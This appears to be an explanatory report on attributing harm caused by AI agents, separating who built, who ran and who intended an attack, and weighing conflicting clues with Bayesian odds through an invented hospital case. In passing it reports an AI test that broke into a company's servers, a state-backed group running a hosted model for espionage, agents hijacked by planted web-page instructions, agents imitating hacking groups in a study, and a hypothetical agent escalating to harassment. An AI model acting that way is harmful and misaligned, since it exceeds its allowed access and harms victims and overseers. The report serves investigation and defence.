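# Who built the AI behind an attack: weighing conflicting evidence

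## What it means to ask who built a dangerous AI

In July 2026 an AI system broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. When Hugging Face announced the intrusion in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it did not know whose model had done it. It had no attribution, meaning a judgement about who is responsible for an event, held with some degree of certainty. Governments, courts and security firms make such judgements about poisonings, bombings and computer intrusions, usually from incomplete clues that the culprit may have arranged. An AI system that does serious harm raises the same problem, and people tend to treat it as a choice between a state program, a company's laboratory, terrorists or criminals, and an accident.

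More than one of those answers can be true. A company may have trained the model while a state ran it. Calling the harm an accident means that nobody wanted it, but doesn't identify who was responsible. Two analysts can argue at length over whether a company or a state was behind an attack when each has correctly answered a different question.

### Builder, operator and intent

An AI model is the trained core of an AI system, a very large set of numbers (its parameters, or weights) that turns an input into an output. To send messages, run programs or move through a network, a model needs a harness, the software that supplies it with tools, instructions and memory. The model and harness together make an agent. Different people or organisations can build the two, and an investigator may recognise one without the other. Hugging Face thought the harness in its case looked like one made for security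 research, but could not identify the model.

The builder is the organisation that trained the model, and the operator is whoever was running it when it did the harm. Often the operator is a customer who sends requests to a company's servers, where the company logs each request against an account. The builder of an open-weight model has published its parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can run it privately, without the builder seeing what they do with it. Thieves who copied the parameters of an unpublished model could do much the same.

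*The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of AI risks, classifies what caused a risk (a human, an AI system or some mixture) separately from whether it was intended, and counts an outcome as intentional if it was the expected result of pursuing a goal. That definition does not clearly cover recklessness. A laboratory that ran a test knowing it might reach outside systems did not seek the harm, but could hardly call it unexpected. In this report, an accident is harm that neither the builder nor the operator intended, including harm from a test that reaches outside systems. Calling harm an accident does not clear anyone of responsibility for it. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) also separates intentional from unintentional harm by agents, and adds that the distinction does not determine how severe the harm was or whether the operator is responsible for it.

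In real cases, the company that built an AI may or may not be the party that ran it. *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a report by Anthropic, describes an operation in which a group ran one of the company's Claude models. Anthropic labelled the group GTG-1002 and judged it to be sponsored by the Chinese state. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, records developer, deployer and harmed party separately. Its page on *GTG-1002* lists the group as deployer and describes the link with the state as "purported". *Incident 1604*, its entry on the Hugging Face break-in, lists OpenAI as both developer and deployer.

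| Case | Builder | Operator | Did anyone intend the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state's own model, run by its own forces | The state program | A military or intelligence unit | Yes, the operator and probably the builder |
| A company's model, run by a state's hackers (GTG-1002) | The company | The state-backed group | Yes, the operator |
| A stolen model, run by criminals | The laboratory that lost it | The criminals | Yes, the operator |
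| An open-weight model | Whoever trained and published it | Anyone with the hardware | Depends on the operator |
| A company's own test that went out of bounds (Hugging Face) | The company | The same company | No |
| A customer's agent, hijacked by instructions on a web page | The company | The customer | Yes, but only the outsider who planted the instructions |

Harm caused by a hijacked AI agent is hard to classify as an accident, because someone intended it. The builder and operator are both innocent, but an investigator who clears them still has to find out who hijacked the agent.

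How much the builder's identity helps in finding the operator depends on who had access to the model. If a company has never released the model, identifying it is strong evidence that the company also ran it, and theft is the main alternative explanation. Identifying an open-weight model provides almost no evidence of who ran it.

Where a state is the suspect, the unit that switched a system on must also be distinguished from the commander who ordered it. In *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026) set out three levels of attribution for cyber operations that an AI system initiates: which state's system acted, who deployed it, and who commanded the deployment. A finding at one level does not entail a finding at another. They apply the scheme to NotPetya, the destructive malware of 2017, where they regard the forensic case against Russia as resolved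 although no public record shows who authorised the malware to spread beyond Ukraine. The scheme does not cover who built the system. Its technical test is whether a system under a state's effective control carried out the operation, and a military unit that rented a foreign company's model would seem to meet it. The scheme also excludes criminal gangs, since it deals only with states.

### Machine, person and responsible party

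In the older literature on computer intrusions, "who did it?" already had several meanings. Herbert Lin (2016), in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, separates attribution to a machine, to the perpetrator who started the intrusion, and to the adversary who is ultimately responsible. In his invented example, someone attacks a US Defense Department computer in San Francisco. The traffic comes from a computer in Arkansas owned by Karen, who is eighty-four and knows nothing about it. George, who is in Greece, has taken control of her machine. He is a Chinese citizen and a member of a Russian crime group, whose head, Sergey, is a close friend of Ivan, an officer in Russia's security service. Two weeks earlier, Ivan had mentioned to Sergey over dinner that something at the San Francisco facility was giving him trouble, but they did not talk about hacking.

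Investigators can use technical forensics to trace the attack from San Francisco to Arkansas and perhaps on to Greece. They cannot use it to show that George was at the keyboard, because somebody may have stolen his login. For that they need other evidence, such as a question about the facility's security that George posted in a private forum eight days before the attack. Even if they were certain it was George, they would still have to decide who was responsible. Lin thinks there is a plausible case for Greece, China, the crime group or Russia, and that without an agreed convention, choosing among them is a matter of policy and political judgement as well as fact. Investigators can name a machine or a perpetrator from findings about behaviour, but naming an adversary requires a view of somebody's motives.

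For Lin, which of these answers matters depends on what the decision-maker wants to do. An engineer who wants to stop the traffic only needs to identify the machine. A prosecutor needs to identify George, and a government considering retaliation needs to know about Ivan.

An AI agent disrupts the middle of this chain. In an earlier version of the essay, Lin described the perpetrator as "a specific human being pressing the keys". When an agent carries out an intrusion, either nobody presses the keys or somebody does so once, at the start, and thousands of actions follow. Lin mentions that a person's typing rhythm can be distinctive enough to identify them, but an agent's commands have no such rhythm. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues more generally that the more of an attack AI performs, the fewer clues its human perpetrators leave, and that attackers who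 use the same AI tools become harder to tell apart. It also lists the clues that remain: political tensions and motives, a trail of money or stolen data, and the servers from which people direct the agents, so long as people are still directing them.

The inquiry cannot stop at the agent, because agents are not legal entities. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) therefore argues for ways to link an agent's actions to a person or a corporation, even one that is not fully responsible for all of them. Several people may have contributed to what one agent does, including those who trained the model, those who assembled the harness, and whoever wrote the task.

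An agent can leave more evidence than a human intruder in one respect. If it depends on a hosted model, the hosting company has a log of the requests behind the attack, tied to an account. But neither the victim nor the host can link the attack to the account alone, because the victim sees only the agent's actions and the host sees only the account. Chocron and colleagues call this the observability gap. Even when the two cooperate, the logs may not identify the builder, since some firms sell access to open-weight models that others trained. An operator who runs a model on private hardware leaves no such log. Chocron and colleagues also assume that the host is honest, but when a company's own test has gone wrong, the company under suspicion also holds the best evidence.

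### Why accident tends to drop out

Lin observes that attribution usually becomes a concern only after someone has determined that an incident resulted from foul play. If a programming error causes a crash or a wrong output, the problem goes to the engineers and no one looks for a culprit. But he also names separating malicious from accidental behaviour as one of attribution's goals. In his example, an office worker's spreadsheet vanishes, and network records show that his supervisor's computer deleted it. She may be lying or forgetful, she may have been tricked, or an intruder may have used her machine. Still, Lin notes that investigators often presume malice without having identified anyone, because the behaviour in question so rarely has an innocent cause.

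That presumption is sensible for conventional intrusions, where stolen passwords and a patient advance through a network have nearly always meant a person with a purpose. AI agents weaken the inference, because an agent may take the same steps to complete a legitimate task. In its announcement, Hugging Face guessed that the model was either a hosted one whose safeguards the attacker had circumvented or an unrestricted open-weight one. Both guesses assumed a hostile attacker. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) stated that its own models had carried out the intrusion during an internal test. The Record reported that Hugging Face's chief executive then said "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. This was the victim's belief on the day OpenAI published its account, and it concerned only intent, as there was no longer any doubt about who had built and run the models.

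Less dramatic accidents also look hostile from outside. Chocron and colleagues describe a hypothetical agent instructed to reduce cancellations, which finds that guilt-laden messages work and escalates to harassment. The recipient cannot see the ordinary commercial instruction behind the messages.

An operator has an obvious motive to claim an accident, whether or not the claim is true. Lin's discussion of a naval incident suggests how others might test it. If a warship fires on a foreign vessel and the warship's government blames a rogue captain, that government bears the burden of proof. It might hand over the captain's orders and the ship's message traffic, or let the other side interview the crew. This rule works because states have long accepted responsibility for their armed forces, and Lin doubts that it applies to cyber incidents without changes. The nearest equivalent for an AI laboratory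 would be to let outside investigators examine its logs and interview its staff.

### Probability and confidence

Certainty is rare, so an analyst who attributes an attack has to say how sure they are. They start with a prior, the probability they give an explanation before considering a particular clue. An analyst who thinks one in ten intrusions of a certain kind is a test gone wrong has a prior of 10 per cent for that explanation. A clue is an observation that fits one explanation better than another, and how much better (the likelihood ratio) determines how far the analyst should move from the prior. A keyboard set to Russian is a clue, but it may also be a false flag, evidence someone planted to make another party look responsible. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* gives the example of an attacker who tells an AI system to write its scripts in the style of a known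 hacking group.

The US intelligence agencies have a common rule for stating their conclusions, Intelligence Community Directive 203, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) issued as *Analytic Standards* (2015). Analysts who express a probability must take their words from one of two fixed sets.

| Probability | One set of terms | The other set |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
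| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

The scale has no term for 0 or 100 per cent. Its bands are also wide where many attributions fall. "Likely" means a probability of 55 to 80 per cent, which leaves 20 to 45 per cent for all the rival explanations combined.

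Confidence, unlike probability, describes how good the basis for a judgement is. ODNI ties it to the logic behind the judgement, the quantity and quality of the sources, and the analyst's understanding of the topic. Suppose two analysts each see a roughly even chance that the model behind an attack was open-weight. One has studied many similar attacks and found that about half used open-weight models. The other chose even odds because she had no evidence either way. She should have much lower confidence than the first analyst, and one good piece of evidence should usually change her estimate much more.

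ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, so that readers don't merge them, but the confusion has continued. NIU (2024), a paper from the US National Intelligence University that draws on information up to April 2019, traces years of disagreement between agencies over what the confidence levels mean, and the directive still has no criteria for "high", "moderate" or "low". NIU (2024) also argues that confidence and probability are distinct but not independent. An analyst can plausibly say with moderate confidence that Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia. But it makes no sense to say with low confidence that Sylvania will almost certainly invade, because near-certainty requires a stronger basis than low confidence implies.

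Applied to an attack by an AI system, the standard calls for separate statements about builder, operator and intent, because the evidence for each may differ greatly in quality. An analyst might judge with high confidence that a certain company very likely trained the model, but have only weak evidence about who ran it. ODNI also requires analysts to assess plausible alternatives and, where appropriate, to name the signs that would change their minds. The security firm Mandiant did something close to this in a 2013 report that Lin uses as his worked example. It attributed a long espionage campaign to Unit 61398 of the Chinese army with high confidence, and said that anyone who rejected this would have to believe that another well-funded organisation of Chinese speakers had run the same kind of campaign for years, just outside the unit's gates.

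## How probability theory weighs clues that conflict

Mandiant's clues in 2013 largely agreed. An analyst has a harder job when a file name suggests a company and the intruder's tools suggest a foreign intelligence service. She can't discard either clue just because it conflicts with the other, and going by the more striking one is not much better. Probability theory has a short rule for combining them, but most of the work is finding defensible numbers to put into it.

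### The odds form of Bayes' theorem

The rule follows from the definition of a conditional probability. The probability of a hypothesis H given a clue E, written P(H | E), is the probability that both are true divided by the probability of the clue:

P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E)

The probability that both are true also equals the prior probability of H multiplied by the probability of seeing the clue if H is true. Substituting that gives Bayes' theorem:

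P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E)

The awkward term is P(E), the probability of the clue all things considered. An analyst who is comparing two hypotheses does not need it. She writes the theorem once for H and once for a rival K, divides one line by the other, and P(E) cancels:

P(H | E) / P(K | E) = [P(H) / P(K)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | K)]

The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. A clue with a ratio of 1 doesn't change the odds, however strange it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) notes that separating the old odds from the likelihood ratio is useful in practice, because people who disagree about how probable a hypothesis is can often still agree about how strongly it predicts the evidence.

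The US Central Intelligence Agency once tested the odds form on its own analysts. Zlotnick's *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis* describes how the participants supplied only likelihood ratios while a machine kept the running odds. Suppose a foreign army moves troops to a border. The analyst estimates how probable the deployment would be if war were imminent, and how probable it would be if war were not. If the first probability is twice the second, the odds on war double. The analyst never has to defend an overall opinion, and some psychologists had found that people judge single items of evidence better than they combine many. Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), a method that scores each piece of evidence against every hypothesis, rests on the same comparison.

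### An invented case

The following case and its numbers are invented. An AI agent has seriously damaged a hospital's computers, and an analyst wants to know who was running it. She assigns probabilities to four mutually exclusive hypotheses: a state ran it deliberately (30 per cent), a particular company's laboratory ran it and lost control (15 per cent), criminals or terrorists ran it (45 per cent), or something else happened (10 per cent). The last is a catch-all hypothesis, which covers explanations nobody has listed.

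Investigators then find the laboratory's initials in the names of files the agent left behind. The analyst thinks this would happen in 30 per cent of accidents at that laboratory. She puts the chance at 5 per cent under each of the other hypotheses, to allow for coincidence, theft and forgery. The likelihood ratio for the laboratory against any other hypothesis is therefore 0.3 / 0.05, or 6. The odds on the laboratory against the state were 15 to 30, or 1 to 2. Multiplying by 6 makes them 3 to 1.

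To turn odds back into percentages, she multiplies each prior by the probability of the clue under that hypothesis. This gives 0.045 for the laboratory, 0.015 for the state, 0.0225 for criminals or terrorists and 0.005 for the catch-all. These add up to 0.0875, and the laboratory's 0.045 is 51 per cent of that.

Next, the investigators recognise the agent's tools, which earlier inquiries linked to a hacking group that works for the state. The analyst gives this clue a probability of 0.4 if the state was responsible and 0.05 otherwise, so it favours the state over the laboratory by 8 to 1. This changes the odds from 3 to 1 for the laboratory to 8 to 3 for the state. The probability is now 62 per cent for the state and 23 per cent for the laboratory. Had the investigators found the tools first, the state's probability would have risen to 77 per cent, then fallen to the same 62 per cent once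 they found the initials.

Then somebody points out that the tools have been public for a year. The state's hackers are as likely to use them as before, but everyone else is now nearly as likely to. If the probability of the clue is 0.3 under every hypothesis except the state, the ratio for the state over the laboratory falls from 8 to 1.33, and the laboratory is again the most probable builder.

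| Hypothesis | Prior | After the initials | After initials and tools | The same, if the tools are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | 30% | 17% | 62% | 22% |
| Laboratory accident | 15% | 51% | 23% | 49% |
| Criminals or terrorists | 45% | 26% | 12% | 24% |
| Catch-all | 10% | 6% | 3% | 5% |

Between the last two columns, the analyst changed only her estimate of how often people outside the state group use the tools, and the most likely culprit changed as a result. This probability is easy to neglect because estimating it requires knowledge about everyone except the suspect.

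AI may be making it more likely that attackers imitate another group. For *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) instructed agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 to behave like five hacking groups associated with Russia, China and North Korea. They based the instructions on public descriptions in MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of intruders' techniques. In the ten trials on a simulated company network, between 55 and 80 per cent of the techniques the agents used appeared in the catalogue's profile of the group they were imitating. *Synthetic APTs* concludes that attribution from techniques is collapsing, but the result doesn't support so strong a claim. Many techniques are common to several groups, so a match is informative only to the extent that an agent fits the group it imitates better than it fits the others. Matching a catalogue also doesn't show that an agent would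 deceive an investigator. Several of the team work for Alias Robotics, whose framework supplied the agents. Still, the experiment shows that a public profile is enough to produce a fair imitation, so an analyst should consider one more likely than when it took a skilled team.

### How forgery limits a clue

*Rising From the Ashes* (2026) notes that attackers plant false flags and reuse other groups' tools to mislead investigators. This limits how strongly a forgeable clue can point to a suspect. The likelihood ratio is the probability of finding the clue if the suspect is guilty, divided by the probability of finding it if a rival is guilty. The first probability can't exceed 1, and the second can't be lower than the probability that the rival would plant the clue. If rivals plant it in one attack out of twenty, the ratio can't exceed 20, even if the real culprit always leaves the clue.

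In the hospital case the ratio is only 6, because the laboratory's accidents leave the initials 30 per cent of the time and rivals would leave or plant them in 5 per cent of attacks. If the analyst raises the figure for rivals to 15 per cent, the ratio drops to 2, and the initials raise the laboratory's probability from 15 per cent to 26 per cent instead of 51 per cent. If the figure for rivals is 30 per cent, the initials don't change the probability. If it is higher, finding them is evidence that the laboratory is innocent.

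A single planting rate for all rivals is a simplification. Criminals who want a ransom may gain little from framing an AI company, while a state that fears retaliation gains a lot. If criminals would plant the initials in file names in 2 per cent of attacks and the state in 20 per cent, the clue favours the laboratory over criminals by 15 to 1 but over the state by only 1.5 to 1.

Forgers prefer clues that investigators will notice and believe. A clue with a well-known meaning is therefore more likely to have been planted than an obscure one, and it becomes weaker evidence as more people learn what it means. Clues that require access the forger doesn't have, such as access to the parameters of an unreleased model, lose less of their value as evidence.

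A clue that could be forged is still evidence, and some analysts overreact by ignoring all such clues. A culprit who might have planted a clue did not necessarily do so, and the extra assumption that they did makes the forgery hypothesis less probable. *An Argumentation-Based Framework to Address the Attribution Problem in Cyber-Warfare* (2014) includes deception in its formal model as an explicit rule, which generates a counter-argument to the conclusion the clue would otherwise support. To treat the problem numerically, an analyst can estimate what share of each rival's attacks would contain this particular planted clue.

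*A defense of Columbo* (D'Agostini, 2010) emphasises that beliefs should depend on how a fact came to light as well as on the fact itself. Investigators who already suspect one laboratory and look for its initials are unlikely to find them by coincidence, but if they search ten thousand file names for anything resembling the name of any AI company, they will probably find something no matter who was guilty.

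### Reports from fallible sources

So far the analyst has seen the file names herself, but more often somebody tells her about them. She then has to infer whether the report is true, and from the file names, who built the AI. David Schum, who studied evidence in law and intelligence, calls such chains cascaded inference.

Schum (2013), in *Inference Networks and the Evaluation of Evidence*, illustrates them with the case of Nicola Sacco and Bartolomeo Vanzetti, two anarchists whom Massachusetts executed in 1927 for the murder of a payroll guard. A factory worker named Pelser testified that he saw Sacco at the scene. Write h for the probability that Pelser would report this if Sacco was there, and f for the probability that he would report it if Sacco wasn't. Where H is Sacco's guilt and E his presence, the testimony has this likelihood ratio:

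[P(E | H) × (h − f) + f] / [P(E | not H) × (h − f) + f]

If Sacco fired the shots, he was there, so P(E | H) is 1 and the numerator is h. Suppose, with invented figures, that an innocent Sacco had a 5 per cent chance of being there. A perfect witness would then give a ratio of 1 / 0.05, or 20. A witness with h at 80 per cent and f at 10 per cent would give 0.8 / 0.135, a little under 6. Another worker testified that Pelser had dived under a workbench when the shooting began. If Pelser stayed there throughout, he could see nothing, so his report was equally probable whether or not Sacco was there. In that case h equals f and the ratio is 1.

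The workbench affects how much weight Pelser's testimony deserves, though it has no direct bearing on who shot the guard. Schum calls such evidence ancillary. When he and Jay Kadane went through 395 items from the Sacco and Vanzetti case, they classed 231 as ancillary and 164 as directly relevant. In an attribution dispute, ancillary evidence includes who had access to the logs, whether the security firm sells a rival product, and whether an informant has been right before.

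In the hospital case, suppose an informant reports seeing the laboratory's initials, and he would do so 90 per cent of the time if they were there and 10 per cent of the time if they weren't. The same formula gives (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.1) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.1), or 0.34 / 0.14, so the ratio falls from 6 to 2.4. The laboratory's probability rises to 30 per cent instead of 51.

D'Agostini shows that a source's unreliability limits the weight of a clue in the same way that possible forgery does. He divides the probability of a false report by the probability of a true one and calls the result the "lie factor", though it also covers honest mistakes. A report's ratio can't exceed 1 divided by this factor. If the lie factor is one in a thousand, a clue that would have a ratio of a million at first hand has a ratio of at most a thousand when reported. Here the informant's lie factor is 0.1 / 0.9, so nothing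 he reports in this way could have a ratio above 9.

Sometimes the analyst can't give h and f but can say how sure she is of the fact. For example, she may be 70 per cent sure that a blurred screenshot shows the initials. She can then use a rule named after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. She works out the probability that the laboratory built the AI if the initials are there (51 per cent) and if they aren't (12 per cent). The average of the two, weighted by her certainty, is 0.7 × 51 + 0.3 × 12, or about 39 per cent. When she is completely certain, the rule gives the same result as Bayes's theorem.

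The weight in Jeffrey's rule must be the probability of the fact after she has considered everything, and it is an easy mistake to use the reliability of the source instead. The informant is right nine times in ten, but before his report the probability that the initials existed was just under 9 per cent over all the hypotheses together. His report raises it to only 46 per cent. With that weight, Jeffrey's rule gives 30 per cent for the laboratory, which agrees with Schum's formula. Using 90 per cent instead gives 47 per cent for the laboratory, which is far too high.

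Another difficulty is that an analyst's view of a source depends on her view of the case. Zlotnick recalls the Cuban refugees who claimed in 1962 to have seen missiles near Havana. Analysts who thought the Soviet Union would never do anything so foolish also found the refugees hard to believe. This is partly rational, because an improbable report deserves more doubt. *Modelling Competing Legal Arguments using Bayesian Model Comparison and Averaging* (2019) treats credibility as a hidden variable and updates it together with the hypothesis. The same report then lowers the analyst's trust in the source and raises the probability of the surprising hypothesis, whereas an informal reasoner might only trust the source less.

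### Clues with a common source

A witness named Wade testified that he saw a man who "looked like" Sacco. Schum shows that Wade's testimony adds something only to the extent that Pelser's is doubtful. If Sacco was there, a man who looked like him was there too, so anyone who fully believes Pelser learns nothing from Wade.

Multiplying likelihood ratios is correct only if the clues are independent under each hypothesis, meaning that once we assume who the culprit is, finding one clue does not change the chance of finding another. Suppose three security firms each report finding the laboratory's initials. An analyst who multiplies 6 by 6 by 6 gets 216, which raises the probability that the laboratory built the AI from 15 per cent to 97 per cent. But if all three firms examined the same uploaded copy of the same files, their accurate reports amount to only one clue. The correct ratio is then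 still 6, and the correct probability is still 51 per cent.

*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) retells Wittgenstein's example of a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys a second copy of the same newspaper to check it. In its more realistic version, two different newspapers drew on one wire-service report. Reading both provides stronger evidence than reading the same newspaper twice, because one of them might have caught an error, but weaker evidence than two independent investigations.

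Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, used a simple model to calculate how much less evidence agreeing reports provide when their errors are related. A source gives three reports about a yes-or-no question, and each is right 65 per cent of the time. The dependence between the reports ranges from 0, where their errors are unrelated, to 1, where they are copies. The last column below converts the paper's values into the probability that three agreeing reports are right, starting from even odds.

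| Dependence | What three agreeing reports are worth, in independent reports | Probability, from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 86% |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 69% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 65% |

Even a dependence of 0.3 removes nearly half the value. Dependence can especially weaken strong conclusions that rest on many small clues. *A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing and Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) works through an example from process tracing, a method for establishing causes from detailed evidence about a case. If the observations are treated as independent, their combined likelihood ratio is 20.67, just above a threshold of 20. The ratio falls to 13.78 if the correlation between each pair is only 0.02, and to 2.21 if it is 0.30.

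The usual remedy of counting each source once is right only for exact copies. Shao and colleagues gave this instruction to language models that were combining reports. When the reports erred independently, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction almost perfectly, and their answers moved further from the correct probability because they were discarding good evidence. The instruction also hurt a smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5, when the reports were independent, but helped it when they were copies. An analyst who delegates this work to an AI system therefore needs to find out how the reports are related and tell the system.

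Dependence between clues can also make them stronger together. Schum's example is the claim that the fatal bullet came from Sacco's pistol. That claim proves little on its own, since somebody else might have fired the gun, but it becomes much more damaging alongside evidence that Sacco fired it.

The initials and the tools in the hospital case may not be independent either. Someone who planted the laboratory's initials would be unlikely to leave a state's tools beside them, unless they wanted to cause confusion. Fenton, writing on legal reasoning, argues that when several dependent clues bear on several hypotheses, nobody can calculate the likelihood ratio one clue at a time. He proposes using a causal Bayesian network instead, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and a probability attached to each arrow. In this case, arrows would run from a single uploaded file to each of the three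 security firms, and software could then compute any ratio the analyst wants.

### Admissions, denials, silence and claims

An analyst can weigh a suspect's statement like any other clue, by comparing how probable the statement would be if the suspect were responsible with how probable it would be if they were not. The suspect's motives and possible dishonesty matter only insofar as they affect those two probabilities.

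A denial from a company that has not searched its records is weak evidence, because the company would sincerely deny the attack even if one of its tests had got loose unnoticed. In the hospital case, the probability that the laboratory was responsible is 51 per cent after the initials are considered. Suppose that, without searching its records, the laboratory would issue a denial 90 per cent of the time if it was responsible and 95 per cent of the time if it wasn't. Its denial then lowers the probability to 50 per cent. If the laboratory had searched its logs thoroughly and, if responsible, would then deny the attack only 20 per cent of the time, the same denial would lower the probability from 51 to 18 per cent.

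To search its records effectively, the company needs to know what to look for, and the victim holds the record of what the agent did. Chocron and colleagues propose a protocol by which a victim could turn an observed interaction into a request that the company can match to one session and account. Without this kind of matching, a denial may mean only that a keyword search found nothing, whereas with it, a denial would mean that the company had looked in the right place.

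Denials also become weaker evidence over time. Zlotnick uses the example of Soviet assurances in summer 1962 that military aid to Cuba was purely defensive. He argues that, whatever an analyst thought of Soviet honesty, no government's assurance binds it for ever, so the statement loses value as policy changes. A company's denial loses value for a different reason: the company learns more about a past event, and a denial from the first morning doesn't cover what its engineers find in the first week.

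An admission is usually much stronger evidence, since few innocent parties want the blame. If the laboratory would admit a real accident 30 per cent of the time and a non-existent one 0.1 per cent of the time, the ratio is 300, and an admission alone would raise the probability from 15 per cent to 98. But an admission is this strong only on points where it goes against the speaker's interest. "It was ours, and it was an accident" does the laboratory more harm than "it wasn't ours", so it is excellent evidence about the operator. It is almost no evidence about intent, because "we did it on purpose" would do the laboratory even more harm.

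Silence after an attack is only weak evidence against terrorism. Kearns (2021), in *When to Take Credit for Terrorism?*, reports that terrorist groups leave the vast majority of attacks unclaimed. Suppose that criminals or terrorists would stay quiet after 90 per cent of attacks like the one on the hospital, and the other suspects after 98 per cent. Silence then lowers the probability that criminals or terrorists were responsible from 45 per cent to 43 per cent.

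A claim of responsibility is stronger evidence when groups rarely claim other people's attacks. If the chance of a claim is 10 per cent when criminals or terrorists did it and 2 per cent when they didn't, a claim raises the probability that they did it from 45 per cent to 80 per cent. If the chance of a false claim is 5 per cent instead, the probability rises only to 62 per cent. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), more capable organisations are generally more willing to claim attacks, and groups are most likely to do so when they want publicity and expect limited retaliation. The same conditions make false claims attractive. A claim is better evidence if it includes a detail only the attacker could know, because an impostor could seldom supply it.

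Some statements affect events instead of reflecting them, and applying the theorem mechanically to these can mislead. In 1962 President Kennedy publicly warned the Soviet Union against putting strategic missiles in Cuba. Such warnings are more common when missiles are on their way, so a simple application of the theorem would raise the odds that they were coming. But Kennedy presumably hoped his warning would lower those odds. For such statements, Zlotnick suggests that the analyst imagine the odds were even before the statement and judge directly what they would be after it. An attribution team would face the same problem if a government had threatened a named state with reprisals a month before the attack.

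### Choosing a reference class

All these calculations start from priors, which were given in the hospital case. D'Agostini uses boxes of coloured balls to show how much the result depends on them. One kind of box holds only white balls, and another holds one white ball and twelve black. Somebody draws a white ball from an unknown box, which favours the all-white kind by 13 to 1. The probability that the box is all white is then 93 per cent if the two kinds are equally common, but 50 per cent if the mixed kind is thirteen times as common.

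With boxes, the prior comes from a count. For an attack, the analyst must first decide which past events to count, and this set of events is called the reference class. The choice of class can affect the result more than the clue does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a randomly chosen American alive at the start of 2000, whose chance of dying that year was 0.87 per cent. Among those aged 75 or over, the chance was 8.2 per cent. Both figures are correct, but someone who knows that the person is 75 or over should use the second.

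Suppose, again with invented figures, that the analyst has records of 2,000 serious intrusions, of which 10 were laboratory tests that got out of hand. The prior is then 0.5 per cent, and finding the initials raises it to only 3 per cent. If the analyst counts only the 20 intrusions carried out by AI agents, 3 of which were such tests, the prior is 15 per cent and the initials raise it to 51. This narrower class is clearly more relevant, since an AI agent attacked the hospital, but it has so few cases that one runaway test fewer would lower the final figure to 40 per cent and one more would raise it to 60.

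No formula gives the right width for the class, but the analyst should define it by features of the case that she won't use again as clues. If she counts only intrusions by AI agents, she has already used the fact that an agent did it, and can't then multiply by a likelihood ratio for the same fact. She should also ask how the records were made. Kearns reports that about half of unclaimed terrorist attacks are attributed to a particular group, and each of those entries is somebody's earlier judgement. An archive of AI incidents would have a similar defect, because it would include accidents that companies admitted but miss those they concealed or never noticed. If two classes are defensible, she can run the calculation with each and report both answers.

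### When the true explanation is not on the list

Leaving out a hypothesis distorts the probabilities of the remaining hypotheses more than the odds between them. Arbital's *Bayes' rule* gives the example of three named suspects, with 8 per cent left over for everybody else. The odds among the three are correct however that 8 per cent is divided. In the hospital case, the odds after both clues are 8 to 3 for the state over the laboratory, whatever the catch-all contains. But the state's 62 per cent probability depends on the whole list of hypotheses. D'Agostini concludes more generally that evidence can rule a hypothesis out absolutely but can establish one only relative to the alternatives considered.

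The analyst gave both clues a probability of 5 per cent under the catch-all, but that number has no real basis, because she can't say how an unknown explanation would behave. She can see, though, that the two clues together fit nothing on her list well. The probability of finding both was 2 per cent under the state hypothesis, 1.5 per cent under the laboratory accident and 0.25 per cent under criminals or terrorists. Any sufficiently detailed set of clues is improbable, so low figures are a reason to doubt the list only when somebody can think of another explanation that would make the clues much less surprising.

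Suppose a colleague suggests that the laboratory and the state's hackers were running the agent together. That would explain both the initials and the tools, giving them probabilities of 0.3 and 0.4. If the analyst moves 2 of the 10 percentage points she had set aside for unlisted explanations to this joint project, the two clues raise its probability from 2 per cent to 20 per cent. The state's probability falls to 50 per cent and the laboratory's to 19 per cent, still in the ratio of 8 to 3. If she had given unlisted explanations zero probability, no amount of evidence could have raised the new one above zero.

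Inventing a hypothesis after seeing the clues is risky, because an analyst can always tailor one that predicts them all. To guard against this, the analyst has to give the joint project the prior probability it deserved before anyone saw the clues. That prior is usually very low for a complicated story tailored to fit them.

Broad hypotheses create a subtler version of the same problem. Zlotnick imagines a large power that threatens a small neighbour and then moves troops to the border. The hypothesis that it will not invade covers both extreme pressure short of war and doing nothing much. By the time the troops move, earlier threats have ruled out the second possibility. Troop movements are nearly as probable under extreme pressure as under invasion, so they hardly change the odds. An analyst who is attached to the idea that criminals attacked the hospital can similarly fall back on the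 hypothesis that the criminals bought the state's tools. That is legitimate if she lowers the prior to match. If only one criminal group in ten has such tools, the narrower hypothesis gets only a tenth of the prior for criminals.

### When no single prior is defensible

The analyst gave the laboratory a prior probability of 15 per cent. If she couldn't have defended that against someone who preferred 5 or 30, she would overstate what she knows by giving a single figure for the conclusion. The theory of imprecise probabilities lets her keep the whole range. She starts with every prior for the laboratory between 5 and 30 per cent, scales the priors for the other candidates so that each set adds up to 100 per cent, and updates each set on the evidence.

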